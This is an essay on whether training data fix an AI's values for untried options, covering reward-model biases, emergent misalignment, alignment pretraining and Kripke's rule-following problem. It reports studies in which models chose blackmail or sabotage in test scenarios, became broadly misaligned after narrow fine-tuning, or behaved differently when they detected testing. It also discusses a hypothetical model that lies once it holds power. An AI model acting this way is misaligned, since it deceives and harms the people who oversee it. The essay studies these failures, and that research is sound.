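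These results support part of the optimistic case, since a few examples can pick out a concept that the network already has. But the same examples can also pick out a neighbouring concept, and which one they pick out may depend on when pretraining stopped. Truth is also a favourable test for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because facts such as the length of a day on Mercury don't depend on anyone's opinion. People who agree about what freedom is, however, may still disagree about how much comfort to give up for it.

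A model can also represent a value without judging by it or acting on it. A team at Google DeepMind trained the language model Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the traits they wanted it to have. Early versions could list the traits when asked about important values but did not reliably show them in conversation.

### Love or freedom

A reward model only outputs scores, which show which of its base model's concepts affect its judgments, and by how much. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten openly available reward models that ranked high on a public benchmark. Six had base models from Meta's Llama family and four from Google's Gemma family.

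Some of the same researchers had earlier developed exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary as the answer to a question and so finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty. When they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama reward model to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons. Across the ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

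For a more systematic test, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary for each would have taken too much computation, so they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists had sorted by theme. One dictionary separates words about individual goals, or agency (success, ability, freedom), from words about relationships, or communion (love, family, friendship).

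For the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. This pattern reversed for the negative questions. The averages differed by about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma reward models, an average of five were about communion and none were about agency. For the Llama reward models, an average of 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency, so communion words were more common there too. With the second dictionary, which covers moral themes, the Llama reward models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while the Gemma ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher, but most of these differences did not reverse for the negative questions.

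The base models showed the same difference before anyone had made reward models from them. To measure it, Christian and colleagues took the formula for how scores change a language model trained with a KL penalty, and solved it for the scores that would turn one model into another. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score for turning Gemma into Llama is log q − log p, up to a scale and a constant.

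Used alone, this formula gives extreme scores to junk that neither model would ever write, because a tiny probability can still be a thousand times smaller than another. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 scores 0.44, while a fragment with p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻¹² scores almost zero. In a comparison of a small Gemma with a small Llama, the highest-scoring of about 85,500 shared tokens was "Freedom", and the lowest-scoring, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

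Both families represent love and freedom, so they differ in how much weight they give each. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and every capable learner finds the same concepts, that would not by itself settle how to trade them off.

### How much feedback it takes to remove the difference

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. They then varied the amount of data from another collection, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference.

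That number does not hold for every base model. A reward model they built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. It still differed from the others after 106,000 comparisons, the most they tried. Another developer's pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

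A likely reason the gap lasts so long is that people comparing chatbot answers seldom have to choose between love and freedom. Where the comparisons provide little information, the base model's leaning remains. This leaning has a consistent direction across a family of models, unlike the quirks of separately pretrained models described earlier.

The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The training runs used only small models and tracked only agency and communion, and other values might need more data. There is also no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so neither model family is wrong. A reward model that favours the word "freedom" might also approve of an institution that takes freedom away, since nobody tested these models on such an institution.

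### When a little training spreads a long way

Narrow fine-tuning can have much wider effects than the developer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on examples of insecure code. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes how the model became broadly misaligned on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and a typical test for it is to ask the model for advice about an unsatisfactory husband.

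Researchers later reproduced the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers in a test from zero to 40.7 percent. Some models in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) became broadly misaligned after training on obvious lies or on German city names.

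The spread isn't always towards bad behaviour. In late 2025, researchers described "weird generalisation", in which, for example, fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A set of biographical facts can have a similar effect, even when each fact is harmless. Wen and colleagues put about a hundred such facts about Adolf Hitler, including the name of his dog, in a model's prompt as if they were the model's own. When they asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 who it was, it gave Hitler's name about 90 percent of the time from 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onwards. But its accuracy on questions that required combining the identity with other knowledge, such as who its doctor was, swung between 20 and 95 percent from one saved version to the next.

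As optimists hope, a few examples lead the model to a whole character that it already represents, and that character determines how the model behaves in cases the examples never covered. But the character may not be the one the developer had in mind.

Training examples of insecure code fit both "write bad code" and "be harmful in general", because none of them show behavior outside code. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that the general solution fits better even on the narrow task, according to the forum post's summary. One plausible explanation is that pretraining supplies a ready-made representation of a harmful character. Strengthening it would make all the training examples more likely, while the narrow solution would also need a way to confine the change to code, so it would be less simple for this network.

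Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. No strong run stayed better aligned overall while fitting the training data equally well. They also found that, before fine-tuning, a model's internal activity in response to the test questions could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Some of the spread therefore depends on the pretrained network.

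The same data can also push different networks in opposite directions. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of a model on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. Earlier fine-tuning can also affect how widely a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers first taught a model one behaviour without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). When they later taught it a different behaviour under a particular prompt, that behaviour spread more widely than it would have without the first round of training. The first round had brought the model's internal representation of its default character closer to that of the character the prompt evoked.

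A model can become misaligned in this way and still retain the concept of a value such as honesty. Fine-tuning Llama on financial data lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. When researchers strengthened the original model's pattern of activity for honesty in the fine-tuned model, the score rose to 79.4 percent with one method and 74.6 percent with another, but the share of misaligned answers fell only to between 20 and 25 percent. The model still represented honesty, but fine-tuning had changed how much that representation affected its answers.

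### Changing what the model starts from

Developers can try to use the influence of pretraining deliberately. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For one model, about 1 percent of the training data consisted of millions of added synthetic articles, papers and film plots in which an AI system could gain from behaving badly but behaves well. They then asked the models, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action. Some questions described situations from the synthetic documents, and others came from a textbook the researchers had not used to write those documents.

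Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on stopping Anthropic's Claude models from choosing blackmail or sabotage, as they sometimes did in fictional tests. They trained one version of Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists similar temptations, and another on transcripts in which the assistant also explains the values behind its choice. In a third set of transcripts, an assistant gives careful advice to users with ethical dilemmas but faces no temptation itself. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about AI systems behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the principles Claude should follow.

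| Added training | Test | Bad choices without it | Bad choices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | Situations from the documents | 45% | 9% |
| The same documents | Textbook questions | 40% | 6% |
| The same documents, with ordinary post-training for both models | Situations from the documents | 34% | 9% |
| Transcripts of resisting temptation (Kutasov and colleagues) | Similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
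| The same, with the assistant's reasons | Similar temptations | 22% | about 3% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | Temptations for the AI itself | 22% | about 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The results with reasons are the most relevant to underdetermination. A transcript in which an assistant declines to blackmail someone fits many rules, including "decline when the prompt looks like this one". An explanation can identify the feature that mattered. In the comfort example, a rater who chose a familiar life and added "because I decide things for myself there" would give us information we couldn't get from any number of choices between familiar lives. This works only if the network connects the words to the right concept and the rater knows the real reason for the choice.

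The advice transcripts also needed far less data than the temptation transcripts for a similar result, about 3 million tokens against 85 million. They did best on a broader audit of behaviour, which is the better evidence of extrapolation because the audit was quite unlike the training. But some of the benefit may have come from generally better answers rather than the reasons, because a model had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

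Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's own reward model to select the transcripts of resisting temptation, but the result was worse than the 15 percent in the table. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in these situations. This appears to be a real case of a reward model failing on options unlike its training data, even though Anthropic has a great deal of human feedback.

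### How far the change reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging attempt. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. Another copy was trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set. On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller.

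On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared or had no consistent direction. In conversations, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the model trained without them. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models carried out tasks with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

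OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, while the main experiment by Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion. OpenAI suggests that it may have used too few documents or added them too late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of base training, which is evidence against the timing explanation. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues combined theirs with examples of conversation. The two companies used different documents and tests, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

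Google DeepMind's results fall between the two. Training Gemini on conversations that showed the desired traits improved its behaviour on all four tests that differed from the training, with mild to significant gains. Adding documents about the traits helped on most of them. But an early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests made it ask about everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but nearly all the requests were unclear, so "always ask" fitted the examples as well as "ask when it's unclear". Any reader of the examples would have inferred that the model should ask only when a request is unclear, but pretraining did not supply that condition.

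These experiments show that text can change assistants' behaviour in situations unlike the training, by a large amount in some cases and hardly at all in others. But they all measured behaviour, and a system can behave badly without misjudging the options. None of them tested whether text also improves a reward model's scores for new ways of life.

### Have people already written about it?

People may have written a lot about an option that nobody has experienced. There are novels, sermons and philosophical arguments about societies that provide every comfort and make every decision, and a base model's training text probably includes many of them. The comfort institution might therefore be missing from the raters' data but covered in the base model's training text.

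AI is a test case for whether writing about imagined things constrains judgments about real ones. People wrote stories about intelligent machines before any existed, and language models trained on those stories now act as AI assistants. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the training data, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, bad choices fell from 45 to 31 percent on the questions that matched their documents and from 40 to 22 percent on the textbook questions. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated their tests as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. Bad behaviour in their tests was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude.

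So imagined cases influence behaviour in real ones, but not necessarily in the way their writers wanted. A novelist may invent a treacherous machine as a warning, and a network trained to predict the novel can learn that machines are normally treacherous. A reward model might do better by learning from the disapproval of readers and characters. But stories need conflict, so fiction about new societies probably overrepresents those that go wrong. A reward model could therefore learn to give low scores to anything that resembles a dystopia, including a harmless reform described in similar words.

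Coverage is also uneven. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 percent on questions about the situations in those documents, but had no effect on the textbook questions. Writers can describe only what they think of, but a powerful search through possible economies could find an arrangement that depends on something no author has considered, much as the circuit-building algorithm did when it made a radio. A reward model would still score that arrangement, perhaps based on the familiar story its description most resembled.

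## Do a person's dispositions fix an answer for cases nobody has considered?

A reward model's score for an untried way of life can be wrong only if some other score is right. If nobody has rated that way of life, the natural place to look for the right score is what people would say about it. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if a certain situation comes up. A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Perhaps people's dispositions already determine a judgment of every option, and the only problem is that the training data don't reveal it.

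In a 1982 book, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person's dispositions don't settle what they mean even by "plus". He took the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the many replies.

### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer is 5, if you want to go on using "+" as you always have. In the past, she claims, you used it to mean quus:

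x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Quus is a function that gives the same answers as plus for every sum you have ever done but different answers for some you haven't, so your past sums fit both equally well. Kripke agreed that it is crazy to suggest you meant quus when you said "plus". But if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he couldn't find one.

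The sceptic also doubts that learning a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, settles what you meant. You have only ever counted small heaps, the sceptic argues, so by "count" you could have meant something that changes at 57. The same doubt applies to any rule you offer to explain "count". Kripke thought mental images and feelings don't settle the meaning either, since someone could take an image of two heaps as a picture of quus.

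People who try to control AI systems with written principles face the same regress. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that adding caveats to a machine's goal can't exclude every unwanted reading, because each caveat must also be interpreted. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) holds that general principles need interpretation before they yield a judgment in a particular case. A developer could give a system the rule "do no harm" and a page on what harm is without settling whether the all-providing institution harms anyone.

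### Not knowing, or nothing to know

The sceptic claims that there is no fact about what you meant, not just that you can't be sure of it. She lets you remember everything you ever did and thought, and inspect every fact about your own mind. If you still can't find a fact that made plus what you meant, she concludes that there wasn't one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the claim is that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what the speaker means.

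*The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo, 2011), a lecture handout, compares this problem with two older puzzles. David Hume asked why the future should resemble the past, for example why the next emerald should be green. Nelson Goodman asked which resemblance we should expect to continue, since every emerald so far has also been "grue", meaning green until some date and blue afterwards. Kripke's sceptic asks why my word "green" doesn't mean grue. Someone who knew the colour of every emerald that will ever exist would not need to solve the first two puzzles but would still face the third.

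The chess player who lost her queen raised a question about knowledge, since she presumably did want to win and a good enough look inside her head might show it. If the sceptic is right, there are other cases where even a complete look inside someone's head would not settle the answer, because there is no fact to find. Better measurement would help developers with the first kind of case, but in the second somebody would have to choose the answer.

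Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and hardly anyone accepts it. The relevant question is therefore what the best reply to the sceptic relies on, and whether that is also available for new questions of value.

### "Harm" and its rivals

We can construct an analogue of quus for values. Say that an act "quarms" someone if it harms them and belongs to a kind of act that people had already judged by today. All past uses of "harm" also fit "quarm", but a rule against quarming would permit a new institution to do anything of a kind that nobody had judged by today. This reading of "harm" is as silly as quus, and a reply that rules out quus would probably rule it out too.

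But "harm" also has plausible rival meanings. Harming people could mean leaving their wants unmet, or it could mean taking away their control over their own lives. Robbery and imprisonment usually do both, so the two rules agree about them. The institution meets every want and makes every decision, so it harms people only under the second rule. Neither rule contains an arbitrary switch like the one at 57. Someone who has used the word correctly all her life may be unable to say which rule she was following, and perhaps nothing about her favours either. A successful answer to Kripke's sceptic would therefore rule out only the silly rivals.

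### What she would say if asked

A widely discussed reply to the sceptic is that you meant plus because you would have given the sum for any numbers someone asked about. Kripke raised three difficulties for it.

Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and your dispositions then fit both functions. A person can hear a description of the institution in an afternoon, so it doesn't raise this difficulty, but other options do. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) imagines a superintelligent system that must decide whether an interaction involving a million bots and a very complex data structure would be manipulative. People have no disposition to answer that question if none of them could understand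 it.

Dispositions also include errors. Someone who always forgets to carry would answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call that a mistake, but if people mean whatever function their answers follow, this person means an odd function for which 28 is correct. Similarly, if raters' dispositions determined which answers are better, raters who are reliably impressed by confident, wrong answers would be right to prefer them.

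What someone would do also differs from what they ought to do. If you mean plus, you ought to answer 125, even if you are about to answer something else. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning creates such obligations, but the difference is harder to deny for values. A man might be certain that he would approve of the institution after a year inside it and still wonder whether he should, and more predictions of what he would say wouldn't settle that question.

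### Better versions of the same person

Defenders of dispositions reply that the relevant dispositions are those a person would show under better conditions. Simon Blackburn pointed out that we credit a glass with a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. We could similarly credit a person with a disposition to add enormous numbers, although they lack the time and memory to show it.

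Paul Boghossian, a persistent critic of this approach, answered that the two cases differ. The glass would be exactly the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. With a brain like that you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean you now have a disposition to become world champion.

I think this objection carries over to values only when the "better conditions" include a much larger mind. A woman given the relevant facts and a night's sleep is still the same person, and her answer the next morning is good evidence of what she values. Enlarging her mind until she can follow a million bots changes her a great deal. There are many ways to do it, they might lead to different verdicts, and nothing about her today determines which of them would keep her values intact.

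Jared Warren has tried to account for errors. On his account, you mean plus if you almost always give the sum in normal conditions, when you are not drunk or exhausted, and if the proportion of other answers tends towards zero as you do more sums. The critics reply that this doesn't exclude a person who means some quus-like function and gives the sum by mistake. We could exclude that person by adding that in normal conditions people answer correctly for the function they mean, but then we would be assuming the fact we set out to explain.

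Listing the normal conditions for a value judgment raises an extra problem, because choosing what goes on the list takes a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable. Verdicts given while drunk are easy to exclude. It is less clear whether to discount a verdict from someone who is angry at an injustice, or from someone who is calm because they have never suffered one.

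### Other replies to the sceptic

David Lewis thought the sceptic had overlooked that some properties are more natural than others. On his view, when several meanings fit the way a person uses a word, the word has the most natural one. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different. An inductive bias towards simple functions plays a similar part in a neural network, but it only explains which function the network learns, whereas Lewis's naturalness is supposed to make one meaning correct.

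Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without first comparing how natural the candidate meanings are. If Lewis is right despite these objections, naturalness would rule out "quarm", because of its cut-off date. But I can't see that it would settle the choice between unmet wants and lost control, since neither has a break like that.

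In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We may say that Jones means plus when his answers agree with everyone else's often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. The practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as other people do. Boghossian and others think this solution undermines itself. If nothing determines which rule governs a word, then nothing determines which rule governs the sentence "Jones means plus", or what counts as using it properly.

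Even if communal agreement is good enough for arithmetic, no community has a practice of judging the institution, though one might develop. George Wilson reads the sceptical solution as allowing facts about meaning that are settled only over time. On a view like his, people would settle whether the institution harms anyone by arguing about it and correcting one another, so there would be no settled answer for a system to find today. If the system joined the argument, it would also help decide the outcome.

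Hannah Ginsborg proposes a kind of normativity more basic than rules. A child who has counted 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40 can have a sense that 42 is the fitting thing to say next, before she grasps any rule for the series. This helps with the third difficulty, because the disposition includes a sense of what one ought to say. It doesn't cover sums that nobody can attempt, and it may not produce agreement about new ways of life. Two sisters may each feel that their choice fits everything they have ever cared about, though one accepts the institution and the other refuses it.

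Other philosophers, including John McDowell and Barry Stroud, reject the demand for an explanation. They think that a person's meaning plus by "+" is a basic fact, with nothing simpler underlying it. Boghossian is sympathetic to this view about thought, though not about language, but he also found a problem with it. Applying a rule to a case seems to require an inference, and making an inference is itself following a rule, which starts a regress. Miller answers that someone trained in a practice applies the rule directly, without an inference. That sounds right for 68 + 57, where years of schooling let you answer 125 immediately, but it helps less in cases nobody has been trained for.

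### The chief executive's teddy bears

In an Alignment Forum essay, Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proved with Mindermann that values can't be told apart from mistakes by behaviour, described a case meant to leave readers undecided. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximise its share price, using examples of good and bad decisions. The system switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. Everything that follows is part of its plan. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in the world. The bears are excellent listeners, run their owners' social media accounts very well, and bring them great prestige.

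Two concepts no longer apply clearly here, and Armstrong treats them differently. Share price has stopped measuring what the shareholders get, which is unexpected but not morally puzzling, since someone can try to estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the lost shares. Whether it was acceptable to make the bears is a new moral question, which people will approach by comparing the case with pets, servants, or other uses of human tissue. Armstrong's own reaction was that he needed to think and know more, and that he could decide either way.

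He concludes that our values in such cases are under-defined but not undefined. Our judgments may depend heavily on which analogies come to mind first, or on how we heard the story. This differs from Kripke's problem, where you would answer 125 whichever sum you had done before.

A toy model shows how a person's dispositions could fail to fix an answer. Suppose a woman judges the institution by comparing it with a good hotel and a happy childhood, which count in its favor, and with a prison and an asylum, which count against it. She takes the comparisons in some order and stops once two point the same way. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 end in approval and 12 in refusal. Even if we knew all her dispositions without error, they would not give us a single verdict. To average over the orders, we would have to decide how much each one counts. If the institution also tortured its residents, all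 the comparisons that came to mind might be damning, and then she would refuse it in every order, so her dispositions would fix an answer in that case.

Armstrong adds that people's extrapolations rarely fail disastrously. Few people would conclude, for example, that an executive should hack the stock ticker to raise the price. He admits exceptions, and thinks people are more likely than AI systems to end up at something actively evil, whereas a machine would be lethally indifferent. His claim is based on observation of human-scale choices, not measurement. But he thinks a superintelligent system will inevitably need this skill at extrapolation, because even a mostly good plan has strange side effects. Someone it hires might spend the salary on making the bears, and the system would have to decide whether that is worth preventing.

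### Caring how the gap gets filled

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks it can matter how an AI system answers a question even if people's dispositions leave it open. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is one correct way to extend our moral practices to the case. Different value systems disagree about it, and different ways of refining the concepts within a single value system might too. People can still care a great deal about which way an AI system uses, because one of those ways is their own, even if they couldn't describe it.

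He therefore wants AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to be able to do this eventually, and worries more about whether they will be inclined to. All rational beings might converge on similar scientific methods. But if the human way of extending concepts is partly an accident of our psychology, teaching it would be more like raising someone in a culture.

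"What people would endorse on reflection" is another idealised disposition, so the earlier difficulties apply to it too. Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different philosophy, and compares this with the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned to. But choosing a person still leaves open how that person reflects, and the woman in the toy model could reflect in 24 ways.

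He also thinks the problem matters less often than people suppose. We don't need subtle philosophy to see that a system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. A system that merely stays within the bounds of honesty will meet fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. And borderline cases are often unimportant. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the features that make you doubt it is alive also give you less reason to care about it. I find this last point the least reassuring for the institution, which is hard to judge because two things people care about no longer go together, and a great deal of both is at stake.

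Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that a system could extend wrongly with permanent results. Very capable systems will predict how people respond to each thing the system might say, far better than any teacher or advertiser can. Asking people where persuasion becomes manipulation may not help, because the system may be able to predict that one explanation of a case would lead a person to call it manipulation and another would lead the same person to say it isn't. The order of the analogies in Armstrong's example was a matter of luck, but here the system chooses which explanation the person hears.

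### Moral facts

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or would believe. If they are right, there may be a fact about whether the institution wrongs its residents even where people's dispositions fix no answer or conflicting ones. Realism fits the way moral inquiry feels. Someone who worries about pigs usually seems to be trying to find something out, and a society that approved of slavery seems to have been wrong, not just different from ours. Carlsmith allows that there may be an objectively correct way to do all the philosophy involved.

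J. L. Mackie objected that moral facts would be very odd, and that it is hard to see how we could know about them. Kripke's sceptic can also ask what connects our word "wrong" to the moral fact rather than to something similar. A realist could borrow Lewis's answer and say that wrongness is an especially natural property, but that is a large extra claim.

Moral realism would change the standard for a successful value model more than it would help anyone meet that standard. Raters would report their opinions about the moral facts, and a model trained on those reports would learn their mistakes too. It could match everyone's considered verdict and still be wrong. A system that had reasoned its way to the truth might disagree with all of us, and we would need a way to tell it from a broken one.

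### Does underdetermination make alignment impossible?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks he has proved that reliable alignment can't be achieved. He summarises his paper from the journal *AI & Society* in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A language model can face endlessly many situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them. He compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell people the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Until that moment both fit all the evidence equally well, so he concludes that no research can show which one the model learned. (The date has passed, but a later one would do.)

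Arvan's second function is built like Goodman's predicate "grue". He is right that no finite set of tests logically excludes it. But his claim that tests can never be a reliable guide also depends on the premise that two functions that fit the evidence equally well deserve equal belief. Belrose and Pope's addition network is evidence against that premise, because it generalised well even though almost none of the functions that fitted its training sums would have.

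The premise would also undermine trust in people. Your accountant's record fits "keeps honest books" and "keeps honest books until next March" equally well. Arvan would control AI as societies control people, by encouraging good behaviour and deterring bad behaviour through police, military and social practices. But the whole history of policing fits both "penalties deter people" and "penalties deter people until next March". If the argument shows that safety tests are worthless, it also shows that his remedy is.

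He could reply that we have more to go on with people. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit or undetached rabbit part, and no amount of pointing will exclude the second. People still manage to understand each other. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, think this is because people have similar bodies and experiences, so each can assume a good deal about what the other means. We can assume less about a machine. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background of pictures. They infer that the standard of proof should be higher for AI than for people. That seems right, but evidence could still meet the higher standard.

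Arvan makes a stronger point when he says that language models can detect when researchers are testing them and give answers likely to satisfy the researchers. If so, developers have a specific reason to expect behaviour to change after testing, and they should trust test results less. But this is evidence about particular systems, which researchers can investigate case by case, and the infinite number of possible functions does not strengthen it.

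Research on a network's internals might also help more than Arvan allows. A model that will lie once it has power must be able to recognise that it has power, and if it has already learned to do this, that ability is encoded somewhere in its weights. Arvan replies that such research also samples only a few situations, and that a model may learn misaligned concepts later. Both are serious problems in practice, but fixed weights determine how likely the model is to give each response to each input. Kripke's sceptic denied that there was any fact to find about you, but there is one to find about the model, even if nobody yet knows how to read it from the weights.

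### Language models and the rule for addition

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's challenge to language models. A model's training text is a finite history of use, and they argue that success on such a history, or on a finite set of new cases, doesn't show that the model has acquired the rule. They consider the reply that shared practice settles what is correct, and point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

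Researchers gave ten models 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In the first problem of one pair, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The second problem has the same structure but is about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. The models had to write a general formula for the first problem and then apply it to the second. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored almost the same when they solved the second problem directly, with the larger getting 91.6 percent correct and the smaller 90.2 percent. When they used their own formulas, the scores were 86.9 and 72 percent. With numbers on an extended scale, the scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent.

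In another test, Barman and colleagues spelled out a rule for adding digit by digit and asked the models to record every step. The larger Qwen3 got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those. At 35 digits it got 39 right. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, so newer models may do better. The tests are also finite, so by Barman and colleagues' standard they can show that a model lacks a rule but not that it has one.

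The error problem comes up here too. A model that fails on long sums may have learned addition and be making slips, or it may have learned something like quus. Barman and colleagues argue that slips should become gradually more common as sums get longer. But in their tests of addition, accuracy collapsed once the numbers were longer than those in training, which suggests that the models had learned patterns tied to familiar lengths. On either explanation, we can tell which answers were wrong. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because the correct extension of each rule is known independently of the model. There is no such independent standard for the institution or the teddy bears.

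## Can new options be valued by breaking them into familiar features?

A long sum has a right answer even if nobody has done it, because it consists of short sums. The value of an unfamiliar option might similarly be determined by the values of its familiar features. Nobody has lived in the all-providing institution, but people have judged comfort and freedom all their lives. If an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, a value model that has learned the weights can score any new combination of them.

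Suppose raters compare jobs, homes and towns. When two options differ only by one point of comfort, 73 percent choose the more comfortable one, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives comfort a weight of 1. When two options differ only by one point of freedom, 95 percent choose the freer one, so freedom gets a weight of about 3. The familiar life, with 5 points each of comfort and freedom, then scores 20. The institution, with 10 points of comfort and none of freedom, scores 10, so the value model ranks it below the familiar life even though nobody has rated anything like it.

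### When a sum is enough

The data must vary the features separately enough to identify each weight, but raters don't have to see one feature change at a time. If one comparison adds a point of both comfort and freedom, and another trades a point of one for a point of the other, the two results give both weights. But comparisons between options with c = f, as in the original example, reveal only the sum of the weights. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a similar result for models in which known attributes shift hidden concepts. If the attributes in the data shift the concepts only in some directions, the data identify the concepts only along those directions. Predictions about new attributes then need assumptions that relate those attributes to the old ones.

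People's preferences among the features must also be independent. When options differ in only some features, a person must rank them the same way whatever the fixed values of the other features. If this is true for every choice of which features to fix, then a sum of separate scores, one for each feature, represents the person's preferences. This result requires at least three features and some technical conditions. Each score can follow its own curve, so the tenth point of comfort may add less than the first. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed much of the theory in the 1970s as part of multi-attribute utility theory, a method for decisions that involve several goals.

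Choices that involve chance need a stronger condition, additive independence, which a pair of coin tosses can test. One toss gives a person either (5, 5) or (0, 0), where the numbers are levels of comfort and freedom. The other gives either (5, 0) or (0, 5). Both offer an even chance of comfort and an even chance of freedom, so someone whose values are a weighted sum of the two is indifferent between the tosses. Someone who thinks comfort is worth little without freedom prefers the first toss, which may bring both. But people taking this test have to judge the features in combination, which the weighted sum was supposed to make unnecessary.

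### Features that change each other's value

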